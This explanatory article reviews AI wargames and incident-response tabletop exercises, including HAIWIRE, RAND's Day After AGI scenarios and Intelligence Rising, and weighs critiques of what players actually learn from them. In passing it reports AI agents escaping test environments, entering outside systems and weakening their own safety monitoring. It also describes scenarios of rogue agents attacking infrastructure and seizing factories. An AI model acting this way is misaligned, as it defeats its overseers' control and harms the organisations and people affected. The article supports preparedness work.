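In 2026 D. Scott Phoenix, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, designed a game for a much larger group. About 40 people tested The Endgame in Berkeley, a few days before Phoenix was due to present it to AI executives at a conference. Teams of about three played AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the US and Chinese governments, "Capital" (the investors), "The Public" and "The AI". Over three rounds, they made deals and announced actions, and the game master decided the outcomes. The game took about an hour and a half. There is no known public account of how the executives' session went, and Phoenix did not intend to run the game again.

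The most detailed criticism comes from a professional game designer who played in the Berkeley test and then wrote *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. The designer liked the concept and accepted that Phoenix had needed something people could learn very quickly. The main complaint was that nothing limited what a team could do. If OpenAI's players wanted to release a new model, or China's wanted to launch a cyberattack, they just announced it. Players couldn't tell how much the game master would allow or what would happen when two plans conflicted.

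For founders this is a serious flaw. Much of their work is choosing what not to do, because money, computing power and good people are scarce. In a game where a company can train a new model, build a chip factory and lobby Congress all in one turn, safety work never has to compete for resources, so players don't notice the pressure to skimp on it. The designer proposed limiting actions with five resources: fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Intelligence Rising already does something similar with its talent dice and two actions a round.

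Some teams also had too little to do. Phoenix had already removed the European Union because its players were idle. The three people playing The Public grumbled anxiously for two rounds and then launched some kind of coup against the US government, which was still unresolved when the game ended. The designer blamed a structure that gave every team the same kind of turn, though investors, voters and governments work very differently. One suggestion was to let spectators play the public, with votes and small amounts of money, so the other teams would have to keep them happy.

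The confusion over The AI matters most for teaching. Some players thought the team was an independent superintelligence, while others thought it represented people misusing AI models whose safeguards they had broken. These problems have different remedies. A company can deal with misuse partly by controlling who has access to a model, but this doesn't help if the model is the adversary. Players who left without knowing which they had faced would have learned very little about either. The AI Futures Project's dice avoid this confusion by giving the person playing the AI a definite set of values before the first move.

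In the designer's proposed sequel, the AI's players would begin as spectators and gain powers as the companies released better models. Only the AI's players would know how powerful they had become. Each new model would earn its company money but might be dangerous. This would tie the AI's rise to the other players' choices better than a fixed forecast or an AI team that starts at full strength does.

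The designer had known about AI safety for about a month and was judging a single playtest. That matters less for the complaints about idle teams and missing limits, which are about game design. The designer also believes people learn more from seeing an AI gain power during a game than from reading gloomy posts on the forum LessWrong, but offers only a personal impression as evidence.

### The forecast without the AI player, and the format without the forecast

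Other organisers have borrowed parts of the AI Futures Project's approach. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, has a game for a company retreat that uses the plot of *AI 2027*, but nobody plays the AI. Five teams play the United States, China, the leading AI company, a safety-focused rival and a group of allied countries led by the EU and the UK. A language model acts as game master. Each of the six rounds has half a minute of briefing, then two minutes each for open debate, private deals and writing orders. The rounds take 39 minutes in total, plus the time to work out the results.

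A game this short is much easier to fit into a founder's day. But the most advanced AI's misalignment is written into the background story, and the teams learn of it from the game master's narration, so they can't question the AI or catch it in a lie. They can still learn about rivalry and bargaining under pressure, but they only hear about misalignment, much as they would in a lecture.

The AI Futures Project would like to reach millions of people with an online version in which language models play the other characters. It expects that version to look and feel very different from the four-hour, in-person exercise.

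Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, first ran the original exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then kept the format but wrote a new scenario about farming. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a revised version in Warsaw, with four rounds in three hours. The game opened in January 2029, with China spreading an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and journalists, in roles that matched their expertise.

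In one episode of the game, campaigners organised a strike by vegan employees at a big AI company over the use of its technology in farming, and it worked for a short while. Then American companies achieved AGI, the strikers became replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. Technical staff who assume they could always refuse to build something might want to consider this episode, although its outcome depended on what the players and organisers thought plausible.

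The Warsaw game shows that people outside the AI Futures Project can learn the format and apply it to a new subject within months. Keeping the AI race from dominating the game was harder. All of the group's runs ended with the United States and China heading for war and animal welfare receiving little attention. Some players took this as a warning that their usual campaigning methods would soon stop working, and one said that the animal organisations had come badly underprepared. The organisers stress that the game was not a prediction, and said that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

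## The case for rehearsing a specific emergency

The designers of the games described so far want to change how people think about the coming years. An incident exercise has the narrower purpose of testing whether an organisation's emergency plan would work, including who would notice that an AI system had gone wrong, who has the authority to shut it down, and who phones whom. Even if players' opinions about superintelligence don't change, the exercise is worthwhile if they discover, for example, that the only engineer who can revoke the system's credentials has no deputy.

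Success is also easier to check than it is for Intelligence Rising. The organisers get a list of gaps, and anyone can see a month later which ones the company has closed. The scenario doesn't have to be a good forecast, as long as it tests the right parts of the plan. Girven, who works on RAND's AI exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

### How an incident exercise runs

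HAIWIRE is a free card game that an engineering team can play over lunch. It comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules* set out the steps:

1. The dealer draws an incident card, based on a real AI failure from a public database, and reads it aloud.
2. The group takes about two minutes to agree on a response.
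3. The dealer draws the injects, the new events that complicate the incident. A green incident has two, a yellow one three, and a red one, which involves injury or a risk of death, four.
4. After each inject, the group takes another two minutes to revise its plan and rolls a ten-sided die. On a 1 to 7 the response fails and the problem remains. An 8 or 9 deals with that problem, and a 10 resolves the whole incident.

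Each incident takes 12 to 15 minutes. On one card, the players are a start-up whose medical chatbot has exposed the records of 2.6 million patients. If they decide to take the chatbot offline and warn the patients, an inject might then reveal that most of the log entries from that time have vanished, so they can't tell what else was taken. In another inject, the insurer calls to say that the company's cover lapsed long ago. A founder who doesn't know whether their own company's policy covers a model's mistakes can check that afternoon.

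Players shouldn't draw lessons from the dice, because a careful plan and a hopeless one both fail 70% of the time. Red incidents, the deadliest, are the most likely to end in complete success because they give the group more chances to roll a 10. Leaving aside a few good-news cards that end an incident at once, the chance of at least one 10 is about 34% in four rolls (1 − 0.9⁴) but only 19% in two. Frequent failure does at least make people think of a second plan, and the extended rules make the dice optional. Those rules also let a group of five or more appoint a "Conscience of the Community", who judges how well the others prevented and repaired harm. Otherwise, a technical team could easily spend its two minutes on the fault and forget the people it hurt.

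In-Q-Tel also has a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector just as a geopolitical crisis depends on the detector's classification of a video. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Engineers can take weeks to work out why a complicated system failed, and the plan settles what to do with it in the meantime. An exercise tests whether the company has such a plan. It doesn't yet if half the table wants to switch the model off and the other half wants to keep it running and watch what it does.

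In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had a language model play HAIWIRE by responding to its cards. This took less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. That speed could help an organiser try out new cards. But Hogan and Brennen consider educating the players the main benefit of having people play, and an automated run doesn't provide it.

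### Drills that engineers already know

Security engineers will find most of this familiar. Black Hills Information Security's *The Original Incident Response Card Game* describes Backdoors & Breaches, in which an "Incident Captain" builds an attack from hidden cards and the defenders try to uncover it in time. On-call engineers can practise managing incidents with dastergon's *wheel-of-misfortune* (2018), a role-playing game.

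New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes a free toolkit, the *Rolls & Responders Game Manual*, in which the dice rolls more closely reflect the difficulty of the work. According to the NCSC's *Quick Guide Facilitator*, a routine job such as examining log files succeeds on a roll of 5 or more, using an unfamiliar tool needs at least 10, and extracting the source code of malware needs at least 15. The facilitator also tracks how long each action would take, which is an advantage over HAIWIRE because a correct response may be useless if it takes nine hours.

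Most of these drills start with an intruder, but many AI failures don't involve one. In-Q-Tel and a partner analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and, according to Brennen, found that 95% were unintentional. That share may have changed, since the data ends before chatbots and AI agents became common. Defenders facing an intruder all want the same thing, but when the problem is the company's own product, switching it off costs money, and someone at the table may have good reasons to keep it running. A drill adapted from cybersecurity needs to include that person.

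The evidence for these drills is weaker than their popularity suggests. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, reviewed the academic literature and found that most of the exercises were linear, meaning that events followed a fixed script whatever the participants decided. Most also collected no systematic data on what the trainees learned. This may be partly because the method is established mainly outside universities. Security teams have long run tabletop exercises but have done little to measure their effect, so AI teams that borrow the format also have little evidence of how well it works.

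In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia responding to a simulated incident involving an AI system. CISA later held a second exercise and planned to put the lessons into a playbook for handling AI security incidents jointly, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

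Lucas, a participant who works on AI security, thought CISA had run the exercise very well, but argues in *Thoughts* that its framing, "information sharing", is too broad a problem to solve. A company's customers, competitors and suppliers may all be in the same group, and each has a different reason to keep quiet about a weakness. Lucas would start by asking what information each party needs and why the others aren't sharing it.

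Lucas also wasn't convinced that an AI security incident differs much from an ordinary one, and expected existing processes to adapt. Brennen thinks that few organisations are ready for AI failures and that ordinary incident response leaves a gap. They may both be right about different parts of the plan. The list of people to call at a customer's office is the same whether a person or an agent has stolen a password. But deciding what to do with a model that nobody yet understands is new, so experienced security staff should spend their drill time on that.

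### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND's exercises deal with much larger emergencies. The think tank first used its "Day After" method for nuclear proliferation, then for cyber conflict. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a cyber exercise that put people from the telecommunications and information systems industries beside national security officials. By autumn 2025, RAND had run the AI version, Day After AGI, 52 times with nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. That averages 13 or 14 players per two-hour session.

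Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Nobody has to prepare. In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the members discuss options drawn up by their imaginary staff. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. At the end, the members review their first decisions. Notetakers record which questions the argument depended on and what capabilities and plans people wished they had.

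*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the committee learns that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

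In the first turn, participants' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What participants thought the response would require |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks |

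The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also wanted to shut down the machines at risk, but in all four runs they questioned whether the government could do that on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to reach the companies that ran them. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks too, so any plan that relied on ordinary calls would fail.

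These are good questions to think about in advance, but it is less clear that they show what real senior officials would do. According to the report, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one current or former official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Identifying the attacker was also important partly because the script hides the attacker for the whole first turn.

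A list of what participants wanted also doesn't show whether those things would help. They asked for a way to trace AI attacks quickly, but nobody has yet shown that they would have decided better with one. Smith and colleagues propose testing this by running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied. An engineering team could do the same after its first drill by fixing the two worst gaps, then repeating the emergency to see whether the response is faster.

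*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the second scenario. The committee first heard that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for direct government support. Participants had to judge whether either technical claim was true. They also disagreed about how valuable being first would be. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI, but participants whose main concern was safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China.

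That disagreement probably predated the exercise, and two hours were unlikely to settle it. But officials on either side could act on the gap the exercise revealed in the government's knowledge.

European officials faced a similar problem in exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., July 2026) reports on the sessions, which were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

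The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, which it gave voluntarily and might have slanted. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong model.

### What carries over to company staff

Company staff could learn a lot from playing the developer's side of these conversations. In RAND's games, the committee repeatedly seeks information that only an AI developer would have, and some participants assumed that the government would quickly form a partnership with the labs. A developer's exercise could start with a phone call from the government, and staff would work out who answers it and whether that person can share a model's logs with an agency without asking a lawyer first. A company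 that has never discussed these questions will have to settle them while the agency waits.

The argument about thresholds also applies here. A company can decide in advance that, for example, any agent found using credentials it was never given counts as an emergency, and an exercise shows whether the people on call recognise such an emergency from incomplete evidence. The problem of identifying the cause applies too, because staff have to choose between blocking a user, fixing a bug and taking a model offline before they know whether the cause is misuse, a mistake or a misaligned system.

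Most of the rest doesn't carry over to a company. Engineers have no use for a rehearsal of military deterrence, and the committee's members never deal with the details that a company's response depends on. They can recommend a shutdown and leave their staff to carry it out, but in a company the engineers are the ones who carry it out. They need to know which customers depend on the model, whether a hospital is among them, and whether the off switch works. To find out whether the switch works, they have to try it on a real system in a safe setting, because in a discussion everyone may agree on a command that turns out to do nothing.

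RAND has started to look at companies too. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, earlier research and five tabletop exercises. It suggests that leading developers should have formal routes for escalating a problem, and that smaller companies using AI should begin with a named executive in charge, an inventory of where they use it, and procedures for a person to override it. A founder could use that list to score a first drill, including whether anyone at the table can name the executive.

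### What AI companies are rehearsing

AI companies have published little about their own exercises. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, committed the company to developing safety procedures for incidents. OpenAI told Curi in October 2026 that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

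Curi's report for Axios mainly covers a different kind of preparation. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many in the industry expect a major event within six to 12 months. In October, before the midterm elections, the planners assumed that Democrats would emerge stronger and move fast to shut AI down. Most of the effort goes into briefing members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a catastrophe.

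Playing through a "day after" scenario is largely a rehearsal of politics. A company could be well prepared for the congressional hearings and still have nobody on call who can cut off an agent's access. OpenAI's statement suggests that its teams practise more than that, but there is no known public account of how any company runs these sessions or what it changed afterwards, so outsiders can't judge whether they work.

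The two kinds of preparation overlap on the question of shutting AI down. A proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both parties and some of the industry, although experts question whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Robot Insurgency's players got stuck on much the same problem. Engineers who had tried a shutdown in a drill could give Congress a better briefing on what it would involve.

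### Real incidents as drill material

When IQT Labs built HAIWIRE, players needed some imagination to picture an AI agent causing an emergency. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and OpenAI described agents that had weakened their own safety monitoring. Smaller companies can also base exercises on real incidents. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) records that more than 1,800 exposed installations of an open-source AI assistant leaked sensitive data, including access credentials. A roundup by the AI Incident Database (2025) includes a hiring platform that reportedly exposed the data of about 64 million applicants, partly through a default login.

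Cases like these are useful in training because they are hard to dismiss as science fiction. They also include mundane causes, such as that default login, which a designer aiming for drama might leave out. In the debrief, the group can compare its decisions with what the people involved did.

An invented emergency is still useful. People who have read about a real case already know how it ends, so they recall the answer instead of working it out. The published account may also come from the company that made the mistake. The 2026 incidents were much smaller than the one in Robot Insurgency, and none of them forced anyone to decide whether to disconnect a city's water controls. Drilling only on past cases therefore prepares an organisation only for small incidents.

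The most useful exercise probably starts with a real incident and then departs from it. Curi mentions a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the attacker stole data from tens of thousands of bank customers with the help of Chinese AI models, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding somewhere to sell it. For Anthropic's staff, a drill on this case would begin with one suspicious request among many, and would test whether anyone noticed it and knew whom to call at the bank. The facilitator could then add that the request came from a large customer's account, or that the bank denied losing anything.

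HAIWIRE already combines real incidents with invented injects, although its deck is dated. The 20 incidents include faulty facial recognition, a driverless car that pulled away from the police and a chess-playing robot that fractured a child's finger, but none involves an agent escaping from a test. A team could write a few replacement cards from the 2026 reports in less time than it takes to play the game.

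## The case that such exercises teach the designer's assumptions

Whoever writes the cards for a drill decides what can go wrong in it. In the longer games, the designers also decide how fast AI advances, which parties are represented, which moves are possible and when play stops. Sceptics say players encounter these decisions one at a time over an afternoon and mistake them for discoveries about the world.

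*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a large game at the US Naval War College in 2000, in which American commanders on the brink of war had to act very quickly to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide fast. The commanders were able to strike first and won easily, and the official verdict strongly favored fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the leadership group at work, thought its play was too unrealistic to support that verdict. The players found that speed wins in a game whose directors had removed most of what would have slowed the commanders down.

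The choice of roles can also teach the designer's assumptions. Intelligence Rising's designers dropped roles such as advocacy groups after finding that those roles rarely mattered. But facilitators decided what an advocacy group could achieve in the free-form games, so the finding partly reflects their beliefs about such groups. People who play the later version never see an advocacy campaign change anything. Avin and colleagues called it an open question which organisations will matter for the future of AI, and listed their focus on powerful actors among the game's shortcomings.

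The designer's choice of when to end the game also affects what players learn. Rubel warns that players are more aggressive than real commanders, partly because nobody can die and partly because players don't have to plan for anything after the last move. In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team held back over safety on the final turn. This may show how companies behave in a race, or it may only reflect that the game was ending, since a player who waits on the final turn gets no later chance to act, while a chief executive who waits a year still has a company.

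### When the facilitator's opinion becomes a fact

Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, in which written rules and tables determine the outcomes, from freely assessed games, in which umpires do. If the organisers of a freely assessed game need a certain situation by the third round, the umpires can start from that situation and work out what must have happened to produce it. Rubel says this is most common in educational games. He thinks such games can still expose a flaw in a plan, but that nobody should use them to predict who would win. Most AI exercises are largely of this kind.

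*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) catalogues ways that military games fail. One is undocumented "hand waving", where a controller allows or blocks a move and nobody writes down why. The paper also reprints an earlier essay by Rubel, which explains that when organisers skip ahead in time, the umpires have to assume many decisions that the players never made, and the game becomes "a sort of story told by the umpires". Rubel was describing a shortcut that military organisers take when they run out of time, whereas Intelligence Rising skips two years in every round.

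The online game in which Alphabet broke the treaty shows how much can depend on a single ruling. The person playing Alphabet wanted to pursue AGI in secret but didn't understand how secret moves worked, and assigned the company's talent openly. After that, it was too late to hide the project. The facilitator later wrote that Alphabet, which had more cyber power than the US government, could plausibly have kept its work hidden. The facilitator thought dice should have decided whether it did, but hadn't expected the move.

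If the project had stayed secret, China would have had no open breach to punish. Even after the breach, the person playing China considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. The speed of the attack shocked Alphabet's player, because companies outside the treaty had been doing similar research for years of game time without consequences. The American player's gut sense of disaster therefore came partly from another player's confusion about the rules and the facilitator's guess about world opinion.

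In the designers' defence, the facilitator published these doubts alongside the players' own accounts. Stricter rules may not help. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that teaching games with rigid rules can become so abstract that the scenario no longer resembles reality, while the rules take up everybody's attention. The college's own games with strict rules, used in a course on China, had mixed results.

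Rules can also contain mistakes. In an essay reprinted by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel recalls a student game in which the officers commanding the air forces kept complaining about their results. The staff found that the computer model gave their aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure entered before night-vision equipment existed. The error had lasted for years, but once the officers complained, the staff could trace it to a specific number. A facilitator with the same outdated belief would have left no trace of it.

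Dice don't remove the designer's judgement either, because somebody has to set the odds, and they can also produce freak results. In a naval game that Rubel describes, a small fleet destroyed much of a larger one by rolling five hits in a row, each with a 20% chance. The probability of that is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. One player protested, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Rubel answers that a die represents nothing except itself. Somebody who plays only once can't tell how unlikely such a result was.

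### A pace the designers didn't expect

The best-documented assumption in any of these games is the fast AI progress in Intelligence Rising, which its designers acknowledge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that AI advances faster in the game than the designers' own median estimate because they wanted players to see fast progress as possible. Avin and colleagues had already given three other reasons. Nobody can realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, so transformative AI has to arrive while governments are still recognisable. A fast pace also makes the game more dramatic. And if the technology is only decades away, the people who will have to make decisions about it need to prepare. Avin and colleagues described the fast timeline as a limitation, noted that experts disagreed sharply about timelines, and said they stressed the bias in every debrief.

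AI progress then sped up, and when the facilitators looked back on four years of games, they found the games' pace surprisingly accurate. They were judging their own work, but the later grading of *AI 2027* also suggests that a fast forecast was not far off. Someone who played in 2020 and half-believed the timeline was probably better prepared for 2026 than someone who had learned the designers' actual median forecast from a lecture.

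This is a problem for the sceptics, but it doesn't show that the method is sound. The designers chose the pace for its effect on players, and it turned out to be about right because their median forecast had been too slow. If progress had stalled, the same four-hour exercise would have misled the players just as effectively, and they couldn't have known that from playing it.

The debrief is also late to tell players that the timeline was exaggerated. By then, they have spent an afternoon planning around it, and the correction takes a minute or two. A facilitator could tell them at the start, but players who keep reminding themselves that the timeline is exaggerated may not come to feel that fast progress is possible, which was the reason for exaggerating it.

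### Remembering a game as if it had happened

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that when he tried to discuss advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* more than half the time. They treated the films as "an illustrative historical case", as if the events had happened on another planet and might be repeated here, although none of them thought the films were prophecies.

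Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster can spread probability over several outcomes or admit to not knowing, but an author has to choose one outcome at every point, down to the colour of a character's earrings. The audience then remembers all those choices under a single name. He illustrates the problem in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities left. If a future is so detailed that it takes 100 bits to pick out, somebody needs about 98 bits of evidence before it deserves a separate discussion, and only a few more to be nearly certain of it. A person who opens by asking whether AI will put people into capsules has skipped almost all of the work of gathering that evidence.

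A group that spends a four-hour game on whether China will steal an American company's model may never ask whether AI will arrive as a race between two countries. The memory of a game may also be more persuasive than that of a film, because the players took part. They can very easily say "when we tried a treaty, Microsoft cheated" as if that were a fact about the real Microsoft. Yudkowsky caught himself making this mistake with a novel. He was indignantly explaining that a Vernor Vinge character had seemed weak only because he had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed.

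The comparison with fiction isn't quite fair, since no single author writes a game. The person playing Microsoft chose to cheat, and another group might have reached a different ending. Rubel suggests treating game results as artificial military history, in which an analyst would trace each event to its causes and separate the players' decisions from the umpires' rulings. But he gives far less weight to the history produced by a freely assessed game, and a founder who has played once and has little time is unlikely to do that analysis.

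A better reply is that vividness can correct the mistake of dismissing unfamiliar futures. Avin and colleagues cite 1974 work by DeWeerd, who found that readers tend to reject predictions that don't match their own, yet accept equally strange events once they have happened. An engineer who makes this mistake might need to experience such a future in an exercise to take it seriously. This works for some people, but the same technique would make a false future feel just as plausible, so its value depends on whether the designers were right.

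The bias can also run towards reassurance. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. Game designers have the same problem, since a game would end too early if a hidden AI killed everyone in the first round. Most games therefore give players warning signs and several rounds in which to react, and people who worry about a sudden catastrophe could complain that this teaches false comfort.

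### Who comes, and who objects

Many of the people who run and play these games were already worried about AI. A grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism's Long-Term Future Fund supported the early work on Intelligence Rising, and the game's players have mostly come through word of mouth. According to an article in War on the Rocks, wargames produce "human data", shaped by what players know, what their profession takes for granted and how much risk their careers have taught them to accept. If all the players are safety researchers, the way they play White House officials will reflect safety researchers' assumptions.

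In the treaty game, for example, the American player, who had spearheaded the treaty, wondered afterwards whether they had been modelling a real administration or playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government, and admitted to switching between the two. China's player thought they had played China as too worried about its reputation abroad, when real officials probably care more about keeping their position at home. Avin and colleagues also noticed that agreements were easier to reach when the players favoured cooperation.

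Participant selection does the most harm in the debrief. Avin and colleagues consider that discussion crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, but it only works if somebody in the room disagrees. Nobody questions the assumption that an AI company could hide a breakthrough from its government for a year if the facilitator and all the players share it.

Even a sceptic who attends is under pressure to keep quiet. Weuve and colleagues explain that a game needs players to accept its limits temporarily, much as a theatre audience suspends disbelief. A player who refuses is a spoilsport. Experienced organisers also know that some players "fight the scenario", in Rubel's phrase, attacking its premises to have an excuse if they lose. Organisers can't tell these players apart from an engineer with a sound objection to the technology tree.

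Repeating the game with similar people doesn't help much. Rubel describes a military organisation that pooled the findings of many games and gave more weight to whatever came up most often. The same senior experts made the same comments in game after game, so their opinions counted for more each time. Similarly, any belief that Intelligence Rising's three facilitators shared could turn up in all of their games.

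The organisers can fairly answer that people who know a lot about advanced AI are often worried about it, so choosing players for expertise will produce a worried group. That group may also be right, and not every session has been for insiders. But these games still lack a published session with a group made up of well-informed sceptics, which would test the rulings much harder than another conference of people who largely agree.

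### Thirty years of cyber-disasters

Lawson, who has studied the history of cybersecurity scenarios, thinks that AI executives are repeating an old script. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster, unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. He traces the name "day after", which RAND also uses for its exercises, to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that reached 100 million Americans. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had helped change his views.

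One of RAND's best-known studies of this type, from 1996, used a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. By October 2026, the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson judged that cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses so far. Avin and colleagues cite the same study, without criticism, as an example of how wargaming has expanded into new areas. Many other such studies followed, including one on live television and some that Lawson regards as little more than long advertisements for security vendors.

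Lawson argues that such exercises can be a sophisticated form of marketing. A company that plays out an AI catastrophe and then briefs Congress on it is telling a story that it wants Congress to hear. He agrees that some wargaming is serious research, and he doesn't object to planning itself.

The record he describes is a good reason to distrust the dates and scale in a disaster scenario, but it is weaker evidence about whether the exercises were worthwhile, since a fire drill can be useful even if there is never a fire. RAND builds every Day After AGI scenario around an acute crisis, so participants never experience a year in which little happens. That is fine for practising a response, but it gives them no reason to raise their estimate of how often such crises occur.

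Most of the games for engineers have no product to sell, but the designers of Intelligence Rising want officials to conclude that AI needs coordination, so the charge of advocacy is partly fair. Military organisers are fairly relaxed about advocacy. According to Rubel, many US government bodies hold games to get people to "buy into" an idea, and Weuve and colleagues ask only that organisers list persuasion among a game's objectives if that is its purpose. Engineers who know the aim in advance can allow for it.

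Organisers with a stake in the result are also bad at noticing when a game contradicts their assumptions. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played through their plan, and somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet during the attack. The planners seem to have ignored the question because their plan relied on surprise, and the American carriers then ambushed the fleet. Rubel recommends that somebody with no stake in the result do the analysis, but in most AI exercises the same few people design the game, run it and write it up.

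But the story also counts against the sceptics. The right question came up in the Japanese game, against the wishes of those who ran it. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that an American fleet couldn't sail straight to the Philippines without taking island bases on the way, and the navy took years to accept this. Games that could only repeat their designers' assumptions would not have produced either result.

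### Are assumptions easier to see on paper?

Lecturers and scenario writers choose their assumptions too, and these may be harder to notice in an abstract talk than in a game. A lecturer can argue that international cooperation would slow the race without saying who would inspect the data centres. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals run into difficulties as soon as their supporters try to write a plausible story in which the proposal helps. A facilitator has to fill in the same details when a player suggests a treaty.

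Players can also test an assumption through their moves, which readers can't do. In the treaty game, the American and Chinese teams thought their agreement had frozen AI research. At the end of the turn, the facilitator told them that companies outside the game's four teams were still making progress. The teams had found an assumption they would probably have missed in an article, but the facilitator's ruling gave them no evidence about whether real companies would carry on too.

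One advantage of a written scenario is that anyone can object to it, including people who would never be invited to an exercise, and they can take a week to think about it. One reader of *AI 2027* wrote in with strategies that the story had left out. A member of the team replied that none of them had come up in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, but agreed that they were plausible and called the objection the best so far.

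Claims about technology, such as how fast AI will improve or whether a company can hide a breakthrough, are therefore easiest to dispute in a written scenario and harder to dispute in a lecture with references. They are hardest to dispute in a game, because objecting looks like bad sportsmanship.

For claims about how people deal with each other, the order may well be reversed. Students have to trust a lecturer who says that allies will cheat, but players who have just been cheated can ask the culprit why. Some lessons also hardly depend on the scenario. In one homeland security game that Rubel mentions, a state's emergency managers learned that they have to formally request federal help after a disaster because it doesn't come automatically, which was true whatever the designers had assumed about the disaster.

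## Whether people learn more by playing than by listening or reading

A player who learns from a game that allies cheat, or that a state has to ask for federal help, might have learned the same thing from a ten-minute lecture. Organisers therefore need to show that people learn more from a game than from spending the same hours another way, and not only that they know more after the game than before it. Nearly all the research that makes this comparison is about other subjects, such as physics and nursing.

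Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. At an effect size of 0.5, the average person in the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. At 0.1 the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected with no effect.

### Doing something beats listening

The strongest evidence is about active learning in general. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) pooled 225 studies of university courses. Students who did some active work in class scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests than students who only had lectures. About 22% of the active-learning students failed, compared with 34% of the lecture students. In the 16 studies where researchers assigned students at random or gave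 everyone both kinds of teaching, the difference in scores was 0.51 standard deviations, so the finding doesn't depend on weaker study designs.

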